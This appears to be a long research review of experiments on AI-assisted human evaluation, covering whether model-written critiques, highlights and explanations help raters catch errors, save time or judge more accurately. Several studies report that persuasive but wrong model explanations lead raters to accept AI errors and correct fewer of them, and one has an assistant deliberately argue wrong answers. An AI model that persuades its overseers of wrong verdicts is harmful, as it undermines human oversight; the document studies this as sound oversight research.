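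The raters' precision is not reported, and recall would also rise if assisted raters simply marked more words. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because the qualifying test had selected people who did not mark words indiscriminately, and the tool seldom flagged correct words. When two professional proofreaders reviewed its suggestions, about 95% of the words it flagged in ordinary model-written summaries were actual errors, as were almost 99% of those it flagged in news articles.

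Those percentages may be somewhat too high, because the proofreaders saw the tool's suggestions before deciding whether to accept them. Riley and colleagues' translators also saw the false marks they were given, and some left them in place. Still, the tool would have to be much less accurate than this for false reports to account for the whole gain. Only a count of the raters' false reports could show how much of the gain was real.

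In the proofreaders' evaluation, the tool caught only about 40% of the erroneous words overall and 55% in news summaries. If it did about as well on the inserted errors, and raters accepted every correct suggestion and found the remaining errors at the 62.2% rate they achieved working alone, they would have found between 77% and 83% of the erroneous words. The actual figure, 79.4%, falls within that range, so there is no obvious sign that raters stopped looking for errors the tool had not flagged. The estimate is rough, because errors that are hard for the tool to find may also be hard for people.

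Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this more directly. They gave professional translators English-German translations in which a model had already highlighted possible errors. The translators ended with 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 when they worked without help. The model had marked 1.51 per passage, so most of the increase probably came from the model. The researchers had chosen a model that tends to flag too much, reasoning that a person can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error. They had no complete record of the real errors, so they could not say how many of the additional marks were correct.

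The researchers did, however, corrupt some of the translations in places the model had left unmarked. Translators who had the model's help marked these corruptions 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without it, so the help had not made translators more likely to miss blatant errors in the rest of the text. In the researchers' printed example, a sentence about postponing a meeting suddenly turns to squirrels, and a wrong date would be much easier to overlook. Translators also became warier of the model after it had missed such an obvious error, accepting 84% of its suggestions in the document just before a corrupted one and 73% in the document just after.

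## Do critiques save raters time?

In the experiments that recorded times, raters with help often got more done in the same time but seldom finished much sooner. The group that saved the largest percentage of time also missed more errors. Checking a suggested flaw should take less time than finding one, and Zouhar and colleagues built their translation tool on that expectation.

### More flaws in the same six minutes

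In an early version of their summary experiment, Saunders and colleagues timed raters who saw no critiques, four critiques or eight. The figures after ± are one standard error, and the last column is minutes divided by flaws.

| | Minutes per summary | Flaws reported | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 8.5 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 5.5 |
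| Eight critiques | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 4.8 |

With eight critiques, raters reported 77% more flaws than they did without any, and took the same time to within a second. With four, they finished 27 seconds sooner than without any, but that difference is only 1.1 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The researchers describe this group only as "possibly faster".

Raters can produce more per minute without finishing sooner, because they choose how to use the time they save. In the main experiment, raters had no time limit and were told to be thorough, so anyone who saved a minute of searching had good reason to spend it looking for another flaw. Hourly pay also gave them no reason to finish early. Critiques might shorten the work if a company that wanted cheaper ratings told raters to stop after finding one serious flaw, but this experiment did not test that.

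The figures for minutes per flaw include false reports, which also makes the help look somewhat better than it was. In the later check on misleading summaries, contractors judged 73% of the unassisted raters' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted raters'. If the same shares held here, finding a valid flaw took 11.6 minutes without help and 6.7 with eight critiques. That is still a large improvement, though this measure counts a missing detail the same as a critical error.

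### Where the minutes went

In the main experiment, assisted raters took slightly longer per summary than unassisted raters, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of flaws each rater reported. Each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute of work. Raters had to choose a severity level and a category for every flaw, even when they adopted the critic's wording unchanged. Reporting flaws may not account for the whole minute, though, because a confusing summary may both contain more flaws and take longer to read. The researchers excluded times over an hour, which they attributed to breaks or a faulty timer.

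If writing up each flaw also took a minute in the early version, unassisted raters spent about 0.7 minutes writing up flaws and 5.5 minutes reading and searching. Raters with eight critiques spent 1.3 minutes writing up flaws and just under 5 minutes reading and searching. On this estimate, the critiques saved about 35 seconds of reading and searching, which raters used to write up the additional flaws. The estimate is rough, since 35 seconds is only about 1.4 standard errors.

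Most of the task was therefore reading, which critiques do not remove, because a rater has to check each critique against the passage. To speed up this checking, Saunders and colleagues retrained the model to support its critiques with quotes from the summary or the passage. When a rater clicked on a critique, the software highlighted the quotes, and buttons scrolled to them. Raters found no more flaws than before, but they saved a little under a minute.

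Simple text matching, in which the software highlighted the longest strings of characters shared by the critique and the text, saved almost as much time. The benefit seems to have come mainly from reaching the right lines quickly, which hardly requires a language model. Neither method can help much when a summary includes a detail that isn't in the passage. In the summary of Andrew Birkin's character, for example, the critic objected to the silver bus, but the passage had no sentence about a bus to highlight.

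Critiques did speed up raters who only had to choose between two summaries, a task that leaves them no list of flaws to write.

### When more critiques stop paying

A short formula describes the trade-off:

time saved = searching avoided − (number of critiques × average time to check one)

The average checking time has to include false critiques, because a rater must read and check them before rejecting them. False critiques may take longer to check than true ones. A rater can accept a true critique on finding the sentence that proves it, but may have to search the whole passage to be sure that nothing in it proves a false one.

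In an invented example, checking a critique takes 30 seconds, and each true critique saves 90 seconds of searching. The critic lists its best critiques first. Three of the first four critiques are true, one of the next four is true, and the last four are false.

| Critiques shown | True critiques | Searching avoided | Checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 min | 2 min | 2.5 min |
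| 8 | 4 | 6 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 12 | 4 | 6 min | 6 min | none |

Showing a rater eight critiques instead of four adds half a minute, because checking the extra four takes two minutes and saves only a minute and a half of searching. Checking twelve critiques takes as long as the searching they replace. With these times, a critique is worth showing only if it has more than a one in three chance of being true (30 seconds ÷ 90 seconds). Repeated critiques also take up time. The critic made five comments on the word "principals" in the Pompeo summary, so a rater would have had to make five checks for one flaw.

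The formula assumes that the rater would have found the same flaws alone. A critique that names a flaw the rater would have missed may be worth having even though it takes time. In the early experiment, going from four critiques to eight added 0.44 minutes and 0.25 flaws, or about 1.8 minutes per additional flaw. Raters with four critiques averaged 5.5 minutes per flaw, so the extra critiques lowered the average further. They still helped less than the first four, which had added 0.32 flaws and apparently no time.

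Half a minute per check may be realistic for a wrong date in a short article, but arguments take much longer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that rating a single critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that rate, a list of eight would take between 40 minutes and two hours. The raters were filling in a detailed rubric, which is slower than deciding whether to adopt a critique. But the paper also found the model-written critiques disproportionately weak, so a rater would spend much of that time on critiques that aren't useful.

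### Highlighted text

Two other teams timed raters who saw highlighted text. Highlighting is simpler than a critique because it shows raters where to look without explaining what is wrong.

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tested a model called FactCCX on sentences from summaries of news articles. The model highlights the part of the article that should support the sentence and the part of the sentence that may be wrong. In one example, the article said that the blues guitarist B.B. King had left hospital and was resting at home, but the summary said that Angela Moore, a publicist quoted in the article, was resting at home. FactCCX correctly classified the summary sentence as wrong.

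The researchers took 100 such sentences, half of them wrong, and had three crowdworkers judge each one with highlights and three without. With highlights, the average time fell 21%, from 225 seconds to 178. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.16 to 0.25. That is a 61% rise from the unassisted level; the paper reports 38%, which is the gain as a share of the higher figure.

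Agreement was low even with the highlights, and agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Workers who all follow the same misleading highlight will agree with each other, and FactCCX classified only about 73% of sentences correctly in a separate test. The researchers do not report how often the workers in either group were right, so the highlights may have made them faster but less accurate. In about 92% of responses, workers rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful.

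Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, did measure accuracy, using much longer sources: science fiction stories of about 5,200 words. They divided human-written summaries into units of roughly one clause and planted errors in 50 of them by changing names or adding negations. Raters judged these and 50 unaltered units. Some raters saw the story without highlights, some saw it with up to five passages highlighted by a program, and others saw it with highlights on the sentences the researchers had marked as relevant.

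| | No highlights | Program's highlights | Researchers' highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per clause | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds per clause, first five clauses | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Across all clauses, the program's highlights made raters slower, and the researchers' own highlights saved only a second. But on the first five clauses of a summary, the program's highlights saved 27% of the time and the researchers' saved 48%. According to the paper, this is because raters learn where things are in the story as they go. After the first fifth of a summary, they worked much faster with or without highlights. The medians can't be added up to give the total time per summary, so the early savings may have been worth more than the overall figures suggest.

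This learning effect may also explain why FactCCX seemed to do better. Its workers judged single sentences, probably in most cases from an article they had not seen before, so they were like raters starting a new summary. They saved 21% of their time, close to the 27% that raters saved on the first five clauses with the program's highlights.

Of five freelancers who had used the program's highlights on model-written summaries, four found the highlights useful only sometimes. The highlights helped least when a clause was wrong, because the freelancers then had to search the rest of the source to be confident that nothing supported it. Most relied on keyword searches, which one described as "usually a safer bet than using the hints". Krishna and colleagues recommend that raters read the whole source document and not depend on highlights alone.

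### Faster ratings and missed errors

Pre-marked errors had much the same effect on translators' time as critiques had on that of OpenAI's raters. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators took 52 seconds per passage with a model's error marks and 58 without, a saving of 10%. By the paper's figures, time per marked error fell much further, from 71 seconds to 31, but the model had probably supplied most of the marks. The translators still took nearly as long per passage because they checked the model's marks, and those who changed more of them tended to need more time.

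The researchers found that skipping some passages would save more work. Their model found no errors in about 24% of passages, and the translators usually agreed with it. When the researchers replaced the translators' ratings of these passages with full marks, the result changed for only one comparison between two translation systems. Skipping these passages would have cut the work by almost a quarter, compared with 10% for helping translators with every passage. But nobody would check the skipped passages for errors the model had missed, whereas translators who get help still read every passage.

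The largest percentage saving comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which asked 162 people to check short AI answers about science news articles. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had only a model's explanation of whether the answer was right. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong.

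| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it if exactly 30% of the answers that people judged were wrong. People who read the explanations took 45% less time but caught only about two in five wrong answers, while those with the full article caught about three in four. The explanation readers' overall accuracy hardly suffered because most of the answers were right, and they accepted nearly all of those. They evidently saved some of the time by checking less than the other groups did. People who saw the three paragraphs took 28% less time with no sign of this problem, although they did slightly worse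 on answers that summarized several parts of an article.

By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that every version of their fact-checking assistant slowed raters down. Search results shown alone slowed them most, perhaps because raters read the results carefully.

A saving of 21% or 28% would matter to a company that buys many thousands of ratings, but these savings amount to only 47 and 13 seconds. No trial has shown a large absolute saving on tasks of a few minutes, where there was little time to save. Halving the time that OpenAI's raters spent on a summary would have saved only about three minutes. Critiques could save more time on longer texts, where raters have more to search, but length alone may not be enough. The stories in the LongEval trial were long, yet raters who had read one once could find what they needed in it without help.

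## Do critiques make the final verdict more accurate?

There is little evidence that model-written critiques make raters' verdicts on summaries more accurate. OpenAI tested this directly in 2022 and found a gain too small to distinguish from chance. One possible reason, suggested by larger experiments with other kinds of help, is that help tends to improve people's judgement where the model is right and often worsens it where the model is wrong, so average accuracy may hardly change.

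A rater can also find more flaws and still reach a worse verdict. Suppose one summary of a news story gives the wrong year for a court ruling, while another has every fact right but leaves out three small details. A critic lists all four flaws, and the rater accepts them all. The rater has perfect recall and precision, but will choose the wrong summary if they count the flaws instead of weighing them. The risk is realistic, because the extra flaws that critiques helped raters find in OpenAI's main experiment were mostly minor.

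Saunders and colleagues found a similar problem in the model that writes the critiques. They had it pick the honest summary from pairs of one honest and one misleading summary, using two methods. In the first, the model judged directly whether each summary contained flaws. In the second, it wrote several critiques of each summary, and the choice depended on the helpfulness score of the best critique. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never did as well as the first. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favors nit-picking critiques over severe ones.

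### Choosing between two summaries

Before their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues had raters choose between two summaries. This task has no answer key, so the researchers treated the pooled choices of five unassisted raters as ground truth and checked whether critiques brought a single rater's choices closer to it.

Critiques written by people made raters' verdicts more accurate by a statistically significant amount, while the small gain from model-written critiques could have been noise. Raters chose faster with critiques, but the test took far more labeling than the researchers had hoped, and they dropped it. They describe it in two short paragraphs of an appendix, without accuracy figures.

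A rough calculation shows why the test needed so much labeling. The earlier estimate from raters' agreement put a single rater's accuracy at about 85%. If critiques raised that to 90%, the researchers would have needed about 680 choices with critiques and 680 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The ground truth would have taken another 3,400 choices if both groups judged the same pairs.

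Using the majority vote of five raters as the ground truth also biases the result against critiques. If the raters made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time, but raters tend to overlook the same things. When almost everyone misses a flaw in a summary, the majority will choose wrongly, and a rater who chooses correctly because a critique pointed out the flaw will be counted as mistaken. The weak result is therefore poor evidence that critiques are useless. But critiques written by people passed the same test, which suggests that the model's critiques were less useful.

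### Arguments for opposite answers

Researchers can avoid a pooled ground truth by asking questions with known answers. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. For each answer, a professional writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations to support it. Writers earned a bonus each time someone chose the answer they had argued for. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

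The researchers then recruited 194 people who had not read the stories and gave them 90 seconds per question. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had both arguments as well. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, participants chose correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments did not.

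Participants were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so length was not a useful clue. In a survey of 91 participants, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading. These people did no better or worse than the others.

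The researchers thought arguments might work better if someone answered them. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired writers to attack the existing arguments. A counter-argument is closer to a critique because it identifies a fault in a text. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship, and in the wrong answer the ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

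Sixteen participants, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the scoring so that participants could expect to gain from answering only when they were at least 75% sure. Under those rules, participants were wrong 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them.

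People wrote the arguments used in these experiments. Every participant saw one argument for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so the pair could point to the right answer only through the quality of the writing and evidence. A critic that is usually right gives raters more information than such a pair, but it also gives them a reason to stop checking.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

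*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people can rely on a model that is usually right. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. One group had no help, and another read ten passages from Wikipedia. A third read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which gave a verdict and reasons based on the same passages. The fourth read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth read the passages together with the single explanation.

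On average, people judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the model's explanation. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation, compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But the model's own verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanation would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its verdict. The results differed greatly depending on whether the model was right.

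| Help | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people judged the claim less accurately than if they had guessed. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they evidently didn't realize that the explanation needed more checking. Some told the researchers that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model.

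People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labeled the claim false, but its explanation also placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in New York. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. A better model would contradict itself less often, so people would have fewer warning signs when it was still wrong.

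Explanations for both sides protected people from the model's errors, but overall accuracy with them was about 69%, calculated from the table, which is lower than with either the passages or the single explanation. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins, when he ranks fifth. When the researchers prompted the model to argue for the claim, its output repeated that he ranks third, and some participants believed it.

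The numbers for wrong explanations are uncertain because each participant saw only about four of them. The fall from 49% to 35% is about 1.7 times its standard error. The gap between 87% and 35% is much too large to be chance, but some of it exists because the claims the model got wrong were also harder for people.

### How an average can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger experiment, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For each item, three people judged without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. Each group's verdict was its most common answer.

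The items came from eight collections. About half asked for a verdict on something an AI had written or might do, such as which of two replies a user would prefer, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The rest were mostly factual questions and puzzles. The researchers excluded collections on which a screening model scored 70% or more, to leave room for improvement.

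Neither kind of help was a critique. For the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping that participants would weigh the alternatives. For the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about. Participants could edit these answers and had to answer the rest themselves.

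Unassisted groups gave the right verdict on 62.5% of the items, compared with 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with split tasks. On the items that Claude got wrong when answering alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with split tasks.

This loss doesn't show in the average because the groups improved on the items the model got right. Claude alone was right on 65.3% of items, or 653 right and 347 wrong out of every 1,000. The table shows how many of each the groups judged correctly.

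| Out of 1,000 items | No help | Candidate answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude right (653 items) | 498 (76.3%) | 546 (83.6%) | +48 |
| Claude wrong (347 items) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) | −56 |
| All items | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) | −8 |

The unassisted groups' 76.3% accuracy on items Claude got right follows from another published figure. Claude was right on 65.3% of all items, including 15.5% of all items that these groups got wrong, so their accuracy was (65.3 − 15.5) ÷ 65.3, or 76.3%. With candidate answers, accuracy on the items Claude got right was 7.3 percentage points higher. Compared with no assistance, the groups gained 48 correct verdicts where Claude was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

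For split tasks, by the same calculation, the items Gemini got right added 7.3 points to overall accuracy and those it got wrong took away 5.3. Overall accuracy therefore rose by two points, even though the groups corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors.

This loss matters most to a developer who already has an AI rater and wants people to catch its mistakes. Someone who could always tell whether to trust Claude or the unassisted group would be right on 78.0% of items, compared with about 72.4% when the groups had seen the candidate answers. In practice, nobody can choose that well. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between the model's answer and the group's, mostly based on how confident each was, and on average these did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

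### Why people missed the right alternative

Seeing several answers did not make participants skeptical of the one the model ranked first. Shi and colleagues looked at cases in which the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its answers was right. Among participants who picked one of the listed answers, only 11% chose the right one on the deception items and 16% on the items about users' preferences. Participants could not see the ranking, so the top-ranked answer must have appealed to them for another reason, probably its more persuasive explanation.

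In one example, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but the first ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The second had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user had preferred the first, and so did all three unassisted participants. In its reasons, Claude called the question about the movie out of place and praised the second reply's "thoughtful concluding paragraph". All three participants who read these reasons chose the second reply.

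The example also shows a weakness in the ground truth. The researchers had left out the earlier conversation, in which the user had presumably mentioned the movie, so Claude's objection was reasonable given what everyone could see. They also chose this example because all the unassisted participants were right and all the assisted ones were wrong, so such complete reversals may be rare.

With split tasks, participants often had little left to judge. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. In 86.5% of sessions, it had filled in every answer, so the participant was mostly checking the model's work.

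The questions about cultural knowledge also show that help can make people's mistakes more alike. The table compares the accuracy of individual participants and groups of three on the same 1,227 questions.

| | No help | Candidate answers | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60.2% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Three people voting | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |

Help made individuals 7 to 9 points more accurate but groups of three only 1 or 2 points more accurate. Voting corrects one person's mistake when the other two are right, but it can't correct a mistake that all three make by following the same wrong suggestion. A company that buys one rating per text might therefore gain much more from help than one that pools three ratings.

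### Differences between tasks and between participants

The effect of help varied greatly by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of 300 factual questions. That set made up less than 8% of the items, but without it, candidate answers would have raised average accuracy by about 1.3 points instead of lowering it by 0.8.

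The result for those 300 questions should be interpreted cautiously because Claude could search the web when it answered alone, but the version that wrote the candidate answers could not. Participants may therefore have seen a wrong suggestion for a question that counts as one Claude got right. More generally, the researchers divided the items by the model's separate answer, which did not always match the advice participants received.

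When detailed plans for a household robot were unsafe, unassisted groups gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. A developer would probably reject this tradeoff if missing a dangerous plan is worse than refusing a harmless one.

Shi and colleagues warn that their figures do not establish what the help caused. They ran each condition as a separate study between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Just 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of the robot tasks, about 175 each, compared with 43 people for the split-task version. If those 11 were unusually careful, the help would look worse than it was.

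More careful participants could easily explain a difference in overall accuracy, but they explain the opposite changes in the table less well, because careful people should do better both where the model is right and where it is wrong. People who lean towards the model's answers would produce this pattern. Measuring the size of the effect would still require random assignment.

The researchers also found two mistakes in their data that had distorted the comparison. On the factual questions, they had at first included older ratings in the unassisted condition, which gave it about seven votes per question against three in the others. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help wrongly appeared to reduce accuracy. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none from the split-task condition.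 That made split tasks look better than they were. The researchers corrected both mistakes in the published figures.

### Help on the model's least confident answers

Help might do less damage if people got it only when the model was unsure. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), tried this. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on 1,886 questions covering factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. On most of these questions, the model got 68.9% right and groups of people got 49.9%.

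The researchers then selected the questions on which the model was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions in the final test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. About two thirds of the overall gain came from the questions the model had answered correctly.

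Unlike in the larger study, accuracy did not fall where the model was wrong. The questions were so hard that accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. The second suggestion may also have been right in some of these cases, though the researchers found that people tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also tested split tasks, which raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but made no difference on any of the three sets of deception questions. In one kind of failure, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A list of critiques could fail in the same way if every critique is correct but none concerns what the rater has to decide.

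The two studies are not independent, because Rishub Jain led both. He was also first author of the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, in which raters relied on the assistant more appropriately when it showed them evidence without a verdict.

### Giving up a correct answer

The studies so far compared judgments made with and without help by different people, or by the same people on different questions, so they cannot show how often help leads someone to abandon a correct answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. In that study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis, and then decided whether to change their answers.

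Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. In 2.81% of cases, averaged over the eight models in the study, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one. One such case was about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well. The participant changed the answer after the analysis mentioned that the earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The statement was plausible, but it drew attention to a small risk that the participant had been right to discount. A critique that exaggerates a minor flaw could mislead a rater in a similar way.

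People abandoned a right answer more often when the model's answer was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). The analyses still did some good when the model was wrong. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 32 of these cases, and the published rates imply that they switched from right to wrong in about 15.

This result is more encouraging than Shi and colleagues'. One possible reason is that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's analysis, so they had their own opinion to compare it with. But some may have corrected their answers just because they read the question a second time, and the experiment had no comparison group that reread it without an analysis to show how many did.

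### Trust without feedback

Raters of summaries often have no answer key, so they may never find out that a critique misled them. If they saw a poor critic fail a few times, they might learn to discount it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how much such feedback matters in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, one version of the assistant always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. Some experiments added a third version that argued for the right answer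 half the time. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how persuasive the assistant still was.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust the assistant. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers conclude only that the assistant's record made no clear difference without feedback, not that people preferred the bad assistant. Participants tended to trust the assistant at first and to lose that trust only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

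The assistant was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one only if participants had been very confident in their original answer. This is evidence against the idea that raters can safely read false critiques because they will recognize the true ones.

These conditions were harsher than those of ordinary rating work. A critic does not normally set out to defend a wrong answer, and raters cannot question a written critique as these participants could question the assistant. Jones and colleagues found that a bare statement of the assistant's answer was substantially less persuasive than a conversation. Raters of summaries also have the source in front of them, while these participants had to rely on their own reasoning. A company could still give its raters some of the missing feedback by mixing in texts with planted flaws and telling them afterwards which critiques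 were false.

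## Which kind of help works best for checking long answers, and does it last?

Raters who check facts in long answers seem to do best when they see a model's evidence without its verdict. Most of the support for this comes from one Google DeepMind study, and the benefit disappeared when the raters had more practice. In that study, Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help for checking answers from the company's Gemini chatbot. Only search results with selected quotes made raters significantly more accurate.

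The raters could search the web and saw the whole answer, but they judged only one marked sentence in it. The researchers chose single sentences because trustworthy ground truth is easier to collect for a sentence than for a whole answer. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority judgment served as the ground truth.

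### How the assistant checks a sentence

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes, copied word for word from the search results.
4. It explains, with references to the quotes, whether each claim is accurate.
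5. It gives a verdict on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

In a sample report, the assistant checks the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that they supply a significant part of a day's needs. It quotes a health site that recommends 40 mg a day and a US government database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. It calls both claims accurate, with 95% confidence, but its reasoning ignores another article it quotes, which puts the usual range at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. A rater who reads only the verdict would not learn that the sources disagree.

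To calculate the confidence, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded reports in the wrong format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the assistant's verdict, and the share of reports with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 18 of 30 usable reports have the verdict "accurate", the assistant's verdict is "accurate" with 60% confidence. The confidence figures matched the assistant's real accuracy fairly well.

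### Ten groups of raters

The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only about 60% of these, less often than the raters it was supposed to help. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were available, Bridgers (2024) described the usual arrangement as a sandwich, with raters weaker than the assistant and experts stronger than it. This order holds for the full set of sentences but not for these 280.

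Ten separate groups of about 72 people took part, and each person rated about 36 sentences, spending roughly four minutes on each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the report, from search results alone to everything including the confidence. The last group saw two reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

| Help | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
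|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

One caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3% throughout, and only 67.3% fits the two columns on the right. The gain from quotes is therefore about six percentage points, not four.

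The gain has a p-value of 0.023, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it is the best result of nine comparisons. If no kind of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Raters with quotes did significantly better than raters who saw two opposed reports, and slightly better than those who saw a verdict with a confidence score. Their lead over the other groups, including those who also saw reasoning, could be due to chance.

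### Why verdicts gained nothing overall

Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdicts along with the quotes helped when the assistant was right and hurt when it was wrong, and these two large effects nearly cancelled out. The assistant was right on about 168 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 112. Based on the accuracies in the table, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts would judge about 25 more sentences correctly than unassisted raters where it was right, and about 18 fewer where it was wrong. The net gain is seven sentences, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Quotes alone would add about 13 correct judgements where the assistant was right and three where it was wrong.

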